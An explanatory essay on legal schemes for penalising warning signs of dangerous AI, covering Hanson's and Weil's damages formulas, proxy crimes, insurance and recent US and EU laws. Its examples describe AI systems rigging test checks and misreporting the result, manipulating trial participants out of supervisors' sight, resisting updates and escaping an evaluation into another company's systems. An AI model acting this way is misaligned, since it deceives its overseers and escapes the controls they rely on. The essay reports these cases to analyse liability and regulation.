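# Penalising the observable signs of unsafe AI, and how developers can game them

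## What does it mean to penalise a sign of danger rather than the harm?

A sign penalty is a fine, damages award or conviction that follows from a warning sign, without proof that the sign caused the harm the law exists to prevent. In artificial intelligence (AI), the sign would be an observable feature or behaviour of a system or its developer that tends to accompany danger. Courts have long imposed such penalties, for example by convicting people of possessing burglars' tools without proof of any burglary. Some economists and lawyers now want warning signs to affect what developers of the most capable AI models must pay, because the worst disasters those models might cause would leave nobody able to bring a case.

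In an invented example, a developer gives a new model to outside examiners before releasing it. They ask it to repair a faulty program inside a sealed test environment. The model fails to find the fault, so it rewrites the automatic checks until the program passes them. When the examiners ask what it did, it answers that it found and corrected the fault, but the logs show that it changed the checks instead. No customer has used the model, and nobody has been harmed.

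Real models behave in related ways. Slabe (2026) reports in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that METR, which evaluates advanced models, found them routinely trying to cheat, often flagrantly.

### Three rules for one event

Under a harm rule, the developer pays for the damage its system does. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), that a company selling a risky product does not normally bear the cost of injuries to outsiders, and that making it pay gives it a reason to take the right amount of care. Under strict liability, the strictest version of the rule, the company pays however careful it was. The economist Robin Hanson says in *Foom Liability* that the law already treats dynamite and pet tigers this way. The developer of the lying model would owe nothing under a harm rule,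 because the model has not damaged anything.

A conduct rule makes the developer pay for acting carelessly. Here the answer depends on what the staff did. Perhaps they skipped a test that competent developers run, or ignored an earlier lie. If they did everything a careful developer would do, they owe nothing, even though the model lied. (Negligence law, which governs car accidents, asks for both things at once: damage, and too little care.)

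Under a sign rule, the regulator penalises the developer because the model lied. The regulator needs only the examiners' logs as evidence, and does not have to show that anybody was careless or that the lie hurt anyone.

Small changes to the facts pull the rules apart. The harm rule in this table is the strict version.

| What happens | Harm rule | Conduct rule | Sign rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lies in testing; the developer was careful; nobody comes to harm | Owes nothing | Owes nothing | Pays |
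| The developer skips the tests; no lie comes to light; nobody comes to harm | Owes nothing | Pays | Owes nothing |
| The model passes honest tests; the developer was careful; after release it wipes a hospital's records | Pays | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |

Actual proposals tend to mix sign rules and harm rules. Slabe proposes a new criminal offence that would require harm above a set threshold, with a defence for companies that prove they took reasonable precautions. Hanson and Weil would both require an actual injury and increase the amount owed when the incident looks like a narrow escape from something larger, which in effect puts part of a sign rule inside a harm rule.

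### How a sign can predict harm without causing it

The case for penalising a developer for a model's harmless lie is that the lie may come from something dangerous in the model. Suppose the model has acquired an aim its developer never intended, such as getting a passing score by any available means. Examiners cannot see this aim. In a sealed test, it leads the model to rewrite some checks and give a false report. In a bank or a power company, where the model has real permissions, it might lead to a disaster. The lie would not have caused the disaster, but it can serve as a warning because both would have come from the same aim.

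Schauer and Zeckhauser (2007), in *Regulation by generalization*, describe the same structure in a factory. Broken windows, faulty gauges and clocks that show the wrong time tend to go with ungrounded electrical outlets, badly guarded machines and slippery floors. An inattentive employer is behind both the broken windows and the workers' injuries, and neither causes the other. An inspector who sees the windows from the street therefore has some evidence that the machines inside are unsafe. Schauer and Zeckhauser contrast this with a smoking gun, which is evidence of a murder because the murder itself made it smoke.

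A made-up example shows how informative a sign can be. Suppose that 10 of 100 models have the dangerous aim. Suppose also that 6 of those 10 lie to their examiners, and that 9 of the other 90 lie for unrelated reasons (perhaps training left them with a habit of claiming success). Then 6 of the 15 models that lie are dangerous, which is 40 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of all the models. A regulator who knows nothing else about these models has good reason to start with the 15 that lie.

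A developer can avoid a penalty on lying by removing the unintended aim, which removes both the lies and the danger. Or it can leave the aim in place and cut the link between the aim and the lies, for instance by training the model to answer truthfully in the kind of test that examiners run. If every developer did this successfully, 10 of the 100 models would still be dangerous, though none would lie. Schauer and Zeckhauser, who on the whole favour penalising signs, concede that the owner of their factory may simply replace the windows. The developer's choice will depend largely on what each option costs and how easily somebody could catch it masking the sign.

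The common-cause picture is a simplification, because a lie can also cause some of the harm itself by hiding a fault that the developer would have repaired. A model that really stopped lying, both in tests and outside them, would therefore be somewhat safer even if its aims had not changed.

### Burglars' tools and presumed offences

The offence of possessing burglary tools is the standard legal example of punishing one thing in order to target another. Some statutes list the forbidden tools, while others cover anything "commonly used" for burglary, which has allowed courts to convict people for having a screwdriver. Some require the prosecutor to prove that the defendant meant to use the tools in a burglary, and others require only proof that he knew he had them.

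In *Proxy Crimes*, Bystranowski and Mungan (2021) use this offence to define their subject. They define a proxy crime as one that punishes conduct that is harmless or not wrongful in itself, and that society has no independent reason to discourage, in order to reduce some other harm. That harm usually comes from a wrong that is hard to deter or to prove in court. They exclude drink-driving because drunk drivers as a class cause harm without any further wrongdoing, even though some drivers over the limit endanger nobody. A crowbar in a bag, by contrast, causes no harm until somebody uses it in a burglary.

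They sort most proxy crimes by how the punished conduct relates to the real target:

- It may come beforehand and make the wrong easier, as burglary tools do.
- It may come afterwards, as when someone carries more than $10,000 in cash across the US border without reporting it. The law's real targets are the crimes that tend to produce such cash.
- It may be the target offence with the hardest element taken out. A public official who accepts an illegal gratuity has done everything that bribery requires except, provably, give something in return.

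A penalty for the lying model does not fit neatly with any of the rules on this list. Like carrying a crowbar, the lie comes before the harm, but it need not make the harm easier. Testing depends on true reports, so a regulator also has some reason to discourage lying to examiners for its own sake, which makes the rule a little more like the one on drink-driving. Unlike a man who carries a crowbar, the developer did not choose the lie, and may have been as surprised by it as the examiners were.

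What the penalty can achieve also depends on whether the sign helps cause the harm. Burglary is harder without tools, so Bystranowski and Mungan expect some would-be burglars to give up altogether rather than risk being caught with them. The offence therefore does some good even when criminals respond only by leaving their tools at home. But when a factory owner mends the windows, the machines remain as dangerous as before. If a sign merely shares a cause with the harm, a penalty on it has to work by changing the hidden trait behind both or by letting the authorities step in early, which the burglary-tools offence also does. Police who find the tools can stop the burglary, and a regulator who hears of the lie could look more closely at the model before its release.

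Legal theorists noticed offences of this type long before anyone called them proxy crimes. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, called them "presumed" or "evidentiary" offences. One of his examples, which Schauer and Zeckhauser retell, was the offence of possessing shipwrecked property whose identifying marks had been painted over. A lawful owner might want to remove the traces of the previous one, but most people who did it were hiding a theft. According to Schauer's *Bentham on Presumed Offences* (2011), Bentham doubted the need for these offences and accepted them grudgingly, given the defects of the procedure and the judges of his day. He would have preferred courts to treat the altered marks as sufficient proof of theft. He thought legislators created separate offences because they feared that lenient juries would acquit.

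### Rules that catch too much and too little

A rule that measures one thing as a stand-in for another will sometimes give the wrong result. *The governance misspecification problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), discusses AI rules using Frederick Schauer's example of a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. The limit is meant to make driving safe. It is over-inclusive because it prohibits an alert driver from doing 60 on a dry, empty road, and under-inclusive because it allows a driver to do 50 in thick fog. Legislators accept both errors because a number is far easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely. Schauer and Zeckhauser add that leaving police officers to judge each driver's safety would be expensive and open to abuse.

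A penalty on lying models has the same defects. In the figures above, it is over-inclusive because it covers the 9 models that lie without having the dangerous aim, and under-inclusive because it misses the 4 that have the aim and do not lie. Redrafting the rule would probably reduce one error but increase the other. If the regulator counts only repeated and elaborate lies, it will fine fewer harmless models but miss more dangerous ones. How far to narrow the rule depends on how much harm each error does, and missing a dangerous model may be much worse than fining a harmless one.

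### Why the idea appeals to people worried about AI

A harm rule needs a victim who can sue, a working court and a defendant with enough money. Weil told AXRP that an AI catastrophe could remove each of these. Human extinction would leave no plaintiffs. A lesser disaster might still stop the legal system from functioning, and an even smaller one might cost more than anyone could pay. As Weil understood it in 2024, liability insurance tended to top out at around $10 billion. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, calculated that such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million US agencies assign to a statistical life. Weil agreed that this was the right order of magnitude.

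A disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the developer and leave most of the damage unpaid. An even larger disaster would cost the company nothing more, so the threat of damages stops growing just as the danger becomes most serious. In a commentary for LawAI, Weil concludes that liability has to apply to near misses, because nobody could enforce a judgment after the catastrophe.

A victim may not sue even when it can be identified and the defendant can pay. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face did not sue. Slabe recounts that it partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage, and he considers this a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry.

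Conduct rules have a different weakness, since someone must first decide what careful development looks like. Weil told AXRP that the government did not know which steps would make an advanced system safe, and that the leading laboratories did not really know either. *Foom Liability* cites this difficulty as a reason for strict liability.

Penalising the dangerous aim itself would be simplest, but a regulator cannot inspect a model to find out what it is aiming at. *The governance misspecification problem* described the most advanced AI systems of its time as "fundamentally uninterpretable by existing methods". Safety researchers are working on a reliable way to read a model's aims, which would remove much of the reason for relying on signs. Until they have one, a regulator can mainly observe behaviour, and there may be plenty to observe. Hanson thinks it plausible that for every extreme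 disaster there are many similar but less severe incidents.

Legal scholars were debating proxy crimes, which penalise a sign of danger rather than the harm, before anyone applied the idea to AI. Michael Moore, a theorist of criminal law, considers them illegitimate because they punish innocent acts and evade the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan accept some of them where people are badly placed to judge a risk, provided the accused may show that their own act was harmless. Richard McAdams sees them as the legislature's response to offences that are hard to prove, and has written about the ill effects of their spread. Bystranowski and Mungan, who survey these writers, would weigh the harm prevented against the innocent conduct deterred, and would give defendants an affirmative defence. Schauer and Zeckhauser find no difference in principle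 between penalising a reliable sign and the many other ways the law acts on probabilities. Among those writing about AI, Slabe would convict a company only if its system had done real harm and the company could not prove it had taken reasonable precautions. Hanson and Weil would rely on damages, which would increase the closer an incident came to catastrophe.

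## How would a penalty based on warning signs be calculated?

Robin Hanson and Gabriel Weil both want a developer to owe more when an accident involving its system came close to a catastrophe, but they measure closeness differently. Hanson would count the conditions on a fixed list that helped cause the accident, and multiply the damages for each one. Weil would ask a jury how much catastrophic risk the developer took when it released the system, put a price on that risk, and add it to what the developer owes the people it injured.

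### Hanson's formula

*Foom Liability*, which Hanson published in 2023, is about the "foom" scenario, in which an AI system whose job is to improve itself discovers a secret method that works across a very wide range of tasks, and its abilities grow by many orders of magnitude. At some point it becomes an agent with aims of its own, and those aims change radically as it grows. Its owners see nothing worrying until it can hide its plans or fight off attempts to stop it, and then it kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than some people are, but he wanted a policy that would help a great deal if the danger is real and have few drawbacks if it isn't.

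Hanson expects partial versions of this story to be far more common than the full disaster, because so much has to go wrong for the full disaster to happen. An AI might try to hide its plans and get caught, or escape from its owners but be too limited to do lasting damage. If owners must pay heavily for these incidents, and more the closer an incident comes to the full disaster, they have a reason to prevent them. Hanson thinks much of what they do to prevent them would also help prevent the disaster.

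On top of strict liability he would add punitive damages, since some harms will never lead to a penalty and the cases that do reach court have to make up for them. He would also require insurance, so that anybody at substantial risk of owing damages has to show that they could pay. The amount owed would be:

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the damages, and H is the harm the victims suffered. M is a fixed sum greater than zero and F is a multiplier greater than one, both of which policymakers would choose. N is the number of these eight conditions that contributed to causing the harm:

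- the AI was improving itself
- it was agentic, meaning that it acted in pursuit of goals
- it worked on a wide scope of tasks
- it deceived someone intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property that did not belong to its owner

Hanson names the conditions without defining them. One of them, negligent monitoring, fits poorly with strict liability because it requires the court to judge the owner's care. A careful owner still has to pay, but a careless one may pay F times as much.

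M makes the penalty for a close call large even if it did little damage. Suppose an AI does $10,000 of harm, five conditions contributed, and F is 2. Without M, the owner would owe $320,000, which a large company would hardly notice. If M is $1 million, the owner owes about $32 million.

The choice of F matters even more. With M at $1 million, harm of $4 million and F at 2, the damages are $20 million for two conditions and $1.28 billion for all eight. Raising F to 3 increases them to $45 million and about $33 billion. Hanson hoped that people who disagreed about the danger could accept the structure and then argue only about M and F, but a small change in F determines whether a company would survive the penalty in the worst cases.

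In a note added in June 2024, Hanson wrote that victims should receive not much more than D of this money, with the rest going to a much more diffuse recipient. He presumably meant H, since D is the whole award. Limiting the victims' share would make sense, because someone who stood to collect $20 million for a $4 million loss might not try very hard to avoid the loss.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considers the foom scenario likely and is one of the best-known people warning of it, said he could see the scheme helping if it were enforced worldwide.

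### Three ways to count the same accident

Summaries of Hanson's proposal tend to omit the words "contributed to causing harm". In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Filan described it as a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone, with damages that rise for each item checked off, and Weil answered in the same terms. Without the omitted words, damages would also rise for items that did not contribute to the harm, and this extra amount can exceed the rest of the award.

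In a hypothetical accident, a developer supplies an AI system to a warehouse that stores vaccines for a hospital. The system skips its checks on the refrigerators but reports that it did them. The developer could have discovered this from the system's logs, but nobody there reads them, and $4 million of the hospital's vaccines spoil. Two of Hanson's conditions, deception and negligent monitoring, contributed to the loss.

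Three more warning signs were present: the system had been rewriting parts of its own training code, it did many other kinds of work, and a month earlier, on another job, it had tried to stop its owners from updating it. None of this was related to the vaccines. M is again $1 million, and F is 2.

| What the rule counts | Damages | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions that contributed to the loss (Hanson's rule) | ($1m + $4m) × 2^2 = $20m | The hospital lost $4m, the AI caused the loss, and the lie and the poor monitoring each contributed to it |
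| All conditions present, if there was a loss | ($1m + $4m) × 2^5 = $160m | The hospital lost $4m, the AI caused the loss, and five conditions were present |
| All conditions present, with or without a loss | ($1m + $0) × 2^5 = $32m | Five conditions were present |

The last row covers the case where a warehouse worker notices the warm refrigerators and saves the vaccines. The hospital then has nothing to sue over, so a regulator would have to bring the case, and the damages would in effect be a fine. Under this rule, the developer pays more for a harmless incident than it would pay under Hanson's rule for a harmful one.

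Only the second and third rules impose sign penalties. Hanson's own rule raises the award only for conditions that helped cause a proven injury, although it does so because of a much larger injury that never happened. When a reader asked what a near miss would be, Hanson described an event in which someone uses an AI and causes harm that they had a duty to avoid, with one of the eight factors present. An incident that harms nobody would not qualify.

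The causal limit protects developers from paying for features that did no damage, but it also excludes some of the best evidence of danger. A system that resists being updated may well be more alarming than one that fakes a temperature check. Under Hanson's rule, the resistance adds nothing to the award because it spoiled no vaccines. A sign that shares a cause with the danger, like the broken windows of Schauer and Zeckhauser's factory, counts only if it also helped cause the injury being litigated.

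The limit would also be hard to apply. The hospital's lawyers could argue that the system learned to lie while it was rewriting its own training code, in which case self-improvement contributed and the damages double to $40 million. A court would then need to know where the habit of lying came from, and researchers often cannot tell. The second rule avoids this problem because it ignores causes.

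Counting intentional deception raises a different problem of proof, since the court must find that a machine meant to deceive. A bill introduced in the Rhode Island General Assembly, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), contains a possible solution. If a person who behaved as the system did would have had the relevant state of mind, the court would presume that the system had it. The developer could try to rebut this presumption, but not by arguing that AI systems have no mental states.

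### Weil's formula

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. Weil proposes using punitive damages to "pull forward" the liability for these catastrophes into smaller cases where plaintiffs can collect.

Weil's usual example, described in *Your AI Breaks It?*, is an AI system running a clinical trial of a drug with dangerous side effects. When the system cannot recruit enough people honestly, it manipulates people into taking part instead of telling its human supervisors, and some participants fall seriously ill and sue. The drug company probably did not want this, so the system had aims that neither its users nor its makers intended. This system revealed those aims for little gain. One that understood its situation better might have behaved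 well until it had a chance to escape human control, and the developer could not have known in advance which kind it was releasing.

Ordinary damages would pay the patients for their injuries. To these Weil would add the expected cost of the catastrophes that the developer risked, which is the probability of each multiplied by the harm it would do. He gave Filan the illustration of a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, a million deaths would cost $10 trillion, and one ten-thousandth of that is $1 billion. In the same illustration the system also had a one in a million chance of causing human extinction. Eight billion deaths at the same price add another $80 billion, so the risk that is a hundred times less likely makes up nearly all of the bill. (American courts tend to value a death somewhat lower than regulators do, because they leave out what the person's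 life was worth to that person. Weil would change this.)

The developer would pay this money across all the lawsuits in which people could recover. Weil's formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages is:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the punitive award to this plaintiff.
- N is the total expected harm from catastrophes that courts could not compensate. It has nothing to do with the N in Hanson's formula.
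- CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensatory damages.
- CT is all the compensable harm that the developer should have expected its system to cause.
- EP is an elasticity. It measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If halving the expected injury would halve the risk as well, EP is 1. If it would cut the risk by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2.
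- EA is the average of that elasticity over all the compensable harms.

The first fraction sets each plaintiff's share by the severity of their injuries, and the second adjusts it for the kind of accident. Suppose N is $1 billion, leaving extinction aside, and the developer should have expected the trial system to cause $20 million in injuries. Half would come from deceiving and pressuring patients, with an elasticity of 1. The other half would come from clerical slips, such as misreading a chart, with an elasticity of 0.2, because reading charts better makes a system only slightly less likely to turn against its owners. EA is then 0.6. A patient with $2 million in injuries would receive about $167 million in punitive damages if the system had deceived her, and about $33 million if it had misread her chart. If the injuries turn out as expected, the punitive awards total $1 billion.

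This arrangement makes it hard for a developer to reduce its punitive damages by preventing compensable injuries while leaving the catastrophic risk unchanged. If it halves the number of those injuries, its ordinary damages fall by half, but each remaining plaintiff gets twice the share of the same $1 billion. To reduce the punitive damages, it has to reduce N. Weil concedes that a firm might instead eliminate the small incidents altogether.

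Weil suggests estimating N one route to disaster at a time. For an attack on a power grid, for example, evaluators would test how likely the system is to be capable of it, and how likely it would be to attack if it could. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it has the ability and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would then use it, the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000. Adding up the expected harm from every route examined gives a minimum for the total, since evaluators will have missed some routes.

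Weil would also let juries consider more general indicators, including deception, power-seeking, resistance to shutdown and the ability to self-modify. Several of these are also conditions in Hanson's scheme, but here they serve as evidence about a probability, and a sign can raise the award even if it did not contribute to the patient's injury. In this respect, Weil's scheme is closer to a penalty on signs than Hanson's is, although it still requires the system to have caused an injury.

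The jury must estimate N as it stood when the developer trained or released the system, using what the developer knew or should have known. Jurors can't fairly conclude that the system must have been about to kill millions because it hurt people. Weil told Filan that after the accident the risk from that system is, in a sense, zero, since the owner will presumably withdraw it. How the system failed can still show what its makers should have noticed beforehand.

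The scheme could cover more harm if near misses are common, because each lawsuit can recover only what the developer and its insurer are able to pay. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum. With only 10 near misses, they could cover 10 times the maximum. If the most anyone can insure is $10 billion, the damages could cover a disaster that kills a million people in the first case and 10,000 in the second. A system that waited for its chance would produce few near misses, so the scheme is weakest against the kind of AI that worries Weil most. He suggests that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with drugs.

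### Fixed rules or expert estimates

Weil told Filan that Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, though he was recalling this from what he believed was a conversation with Hanson. Weil thinks a formula would limit discretion only a little. Many of the conditions are matters of degree, and he asked what a court should do with a system that is "sorta kinda self-improving". The court could score the condition as a half, but it would then be using the discretion that the formula is supposed to remove.

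He also finds the exponent arbitrary and the equal weights unpersuasive. In the vaccine case, with F at 2, a finding that the system's wide range of work contributed to the loss would double the damages, and so would a finding that it had fought its owners for control, which is surely a worse sign. The award would also be the same whether the system had a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a catastrophe.

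The exponent also gives both sides a reason to dispute what counts as one accident. Suppose four conditions contribute to $4 million of harm. Treated as a single accident, this costs the developer $80 million. If the developer's lawyers can divide it into two accidents, each with $2 million of harm and two conditions, the total falls to $24 million.

Weil admits that the variables in his formula are hard to estimate, but he would rather estimate the right quantity badly than measure something only loosely related to it. In a trial, each side would call experts to argue over how much danger the accident revealed. Juries already put a figure on pain and suffering, which nobody can measure either. Their estimates would not need to be accurate in each case, he argues, as long as they were not consistently too high or too low, because a developer deciding whether to release a model responds to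 what it expects to pay on average.

That works well for random error, but experts' disagreements about AI are not random. Some think a catastrophe is quite likely, and others think the idea is absurd. If their estimates of N differ by a factor of 1,000, so will the awards based on them. A jury that takes its figure from the more appealing expert may be very wrong. Hanson's formula would spare juries this question, but only because legislators would have settled it when they chose M and F, probably with no better information.

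Filan proposed a compromise in which researchers would spend a year looking for a simple formula that gives roughly the same answers as Weil's. Weil liked the idea. In ordinary litigation, an expert could present such a formula and the jury could accept or reject it, while a legislature could write it into a statute and require juries to follow it. Weil did not think anyone yet knew enough to write one. Filan also compared fixed formulas to mandatory minimum sentences, which he thought judges disliked, and Weil agreed that anything that crude would be inadequate.

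Filan also asked Weil about something close to the third rule in the vaccine example, a tax on any model that showed a certain number of dangerous capabilities, payable whatever happened afterwards. Weil, who used to campaign for carbon taxes, was against it. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two AI models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and he did not think anyone could tell in advance which was more dangerous. If regulators could tell, they might simply decide which models to allow. This is why he waits for an injury, which the court can learn from.

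### Making sure that somebody can pay

Neither scheme works if the developer can go bankrupt instead of paying. Hanson says little about insurance except that people at risk must have it. Weil gives it a larger role because he worries about developers who think the danger is imaginary. The threat of damages will not slow down a company that expects never to owe them. But if the company needs a policy before it can train or release a model, it has to persuade an insurer, whose business is assessing the risk of rare losses.

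A regulator could estimate the worst harm a model could do and set the required insurance accordingly. The developer could then release the model only if it found that insurance at a price it could afford. Weil prefers this to a licence that officials grant or refuse.

The insurance limit also determines which risks go into N. If $10 billion is the most anyone can insure, N excludes the risk of a $5 billion accident, because the victims could recover their losses afterwards, but includes the risk of a $50 billion accident. Weil's paper put the limit at $1 trillion, but he told Filan that he would start with a low figure and let developers prove that it should be higher. A company that bought $100 billion of cover would no longer have the risk of the $50 billion accident counted in its punitive damages, so it would have a reason to buy as much insurance as it could.

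*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024), written partly by people at a Japanese insurance company, recommends strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for certain uses and wider punitive damages. It says insurers would need new ways to estimate these risks, including liability for near misses. But if insurers can cover near-miss awards, the developer will pay for them mainly through its premiums, and the premiums will encourage caution only if the insurer can tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

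In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, tort law scholar Mark Geistfeld (2026) argues that making AI businesses strictly liable across the board would duplicate insurance cover and raise the total cost of insuring against injury. If the extra cost is greater than the gain in safety, the rule harms the potential victims it was supposed to protect. The argument is strongest for everyday injuries, such as those from car crashes, for which many people already have their own insurance. It is weaker against the punitive part of Weil's scheme, which concerns disasters that no policy would cover.

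### Malice or recklessness

An American court could not award Weil's damages today, because punitive damages require malice or recklessness. Roughly, the defendant must have intended the harm or known of a serious danger and gone ahead regardless. Ordinary negligence is not enough, and neither is strict liability, which requires no fault at all. Even if the hospital in the vaccine example proved that the developer was negligent in not reading its logs, it would receive only its $4 million. Hanson also describes his extra damages as punitive, so his formula would face the same requirement.

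Weil wants the requirement dropped because he would use punitive damages to charge developers for creating risk, whereas courts use them largely to condemn bad behaviour. A well-meaning developer can create as much risk as a malicious one. He would also need courts to base damages on injuries that never happened, and he knows of no precedent for that. When courts raise damages to make up for injuries that nobody sued over, those injuries usually did happen. The US Constitution also limits the size of punitive damages relative to compensatory ones.

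Weil thinks judges have the power to make both changes but are unlikely to, because they could not easily confine the new rules to AI. He therefore expects a legislature to introduce his form of punitive damages, if anyone does. A statute could also announce the rule before the first accident, while developers can still respond to it, and Weil discusses using one to send part of each award to an AI safety fund. Strict liability looks easier for courts to adopt, because they could add the training and release of advanced AI to the existing category of abnormally dangerous activities.

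### Bills and replies since 2025

Weil has kept to his plan. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk there in February in which he would set out a framework of strict liability, insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Legislators have so far shown interest mainly in strict liability.

Rhode Island's 2025 bill would make developers of very large models strictly liable to non-users when a model does something that would count as negligence, a tort or a crime if a sane adult did it. This applies only if neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended the behaviour or could reasonably have foreseen it.

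A developer could defend itself by showing either that the model met the standard expected of a human doing the same job, or that the injury came from a "capabilities failure", in which the model wasn't good enough at its task but did nothing that would be wrongful in a person. In the vaccine example, the developer would probably owe $4 million, because a warehouse employee who faked the temperature checks would be at least negligent. The bill has no multiplier for near misses and does not require insurance.

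The bill has not become law. BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025), a page on a legislative tracking site, lists the Senate version as dead in June 2025. Representative Carson and three colleagues introduced another version in February 2026, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). BillTrack50 (2026) records that a committee held it for further study a month later.

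Christopher Gilrein of TechNet, a technology industry group, objected to the new bill, arguing that a developer that must pay no matter how careful it was has no incentive to invest in safety (Gilrein, 2026). This seems wrong as stated, because such a developer saves money on every injury it prevents. The objection would work better against a rule that charged the same amount no matter how many people were hurt.

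The most ambitious recent proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), is a model bill for US states that would impose strict liability on the largest developers, but only after a catastrophe. The threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Hanson and Weil take the opposite approach, putting the heaviest charges on small accidents because courts can still function after them. The bill would add no liability for a small accident, however alarming, though victims could still sue under existing law. It also does not require insurance, so the victims of a large enough catastrophe might recover very little.

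Weil had already made this criticism of Anthropic, which in 2024 asked California legislators to focus on companies that cause actual catastrophes. He pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive had signed a statement about the risk of human extinction, and that nobody would be left to hold responsible if humans went extinct.

Other lawyers doubt that AI governance should rely so heavily on damages. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan (2026) still concludes that the urgent need is for government bodies or independent experts with the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs.

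In February 2026, an Illinois state senator introduced a bill to protect developers from civil liability when people use their models to cause catastrophic harm. According to PPC Land (2026), the protection would begin only at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. If so, it would not help the developer in the vaccine case. PPC Land also reports that OpenAI backed the bill, while Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it was opposed.

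## What do AI laws now do when a warning sign appears?

Under the main laws on advanced AI models, a developer whose model shows a warning sign may have to assess the model, reduce its risks or tell the government. The developer can be fined for failing to do so, but not for the sign itself. The developer of the model that lied to its examiners would not be fined for the lie, and probably would not have to report it.

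Four laws matter most. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because they are similar and developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states.

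These laws are fairly mild. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that followed existing industry practice passed.

### Computing power as a legal trigger

All four laws rely on the amount of computation used to train a model. More computation tends to produce a more capable model, which can usually do more damage, although the computation itself harms nobody. It is also fairly easy to count and predict. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions in SB 53. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it must consider whether developers could tell before training a model that the law would cover them, and whether outsiders could check.

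Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations. A general-purpose model above it is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which places it among the models with systemic risk. Roughly, these are models whose failures could do serious damage across the EU. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue at the same time that its model is an exception. The Commission can accept or reject the argument. It can also put a model below the threshold into the category if it considers the model capable enough.

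The state laws set the threshold ten times higher than the EU's, at 10^26 operations, and do not let the developer argue that its model is harmless. The count includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A data centre performing a billion billion operations a second would take about four months to pass the EU's threshold and more than three years to pass the states'.

The states also sort developers by revenue. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold must report certain incidents and publish some basic facts about the model on release. Only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Although revenue is a good guide to who can afford the paperwork, it doesn't reliably show whose model is dangerous. SB 53 includes a finding that smaller companies'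 models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that the state may then need another law.

A developer may cross any of these thresholds without breaking the law. Computation is therefore a sign that triggers duties, but no fines as long as the developer carries out those duties.

### Deception and escape from control

The state laws also name things that a model might do. They share a definition of a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report, and it covers four kinds of event:

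- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury. (The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds.)
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

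A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only three ways a model could do this: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

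Escaping control therefore appears in the definitions twice, but a model that escapes and is back under control before it hurts anyone does not count as an incident on that ground. Deception is the only category that needs no victim, so it is the one place where these laws treat a model's behaviour purely as a sign. SB 53 attaches several conditions to it, which the amended RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat. The model must have:

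- used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer"
- aimed to "subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer
- acted "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior"
- shown, by the way it acted, "materially increased catastrophic risk"

The lying model would probably not meet this test. It lied to outside examiners, and the statutes mention only deception of the developer. The exception for evaluations would not apply, because the examiners had set the model a programming task and were not trying to make it lie. But a false report about a repaired program is weak evidence that the model is now more likely to kill 50 people.

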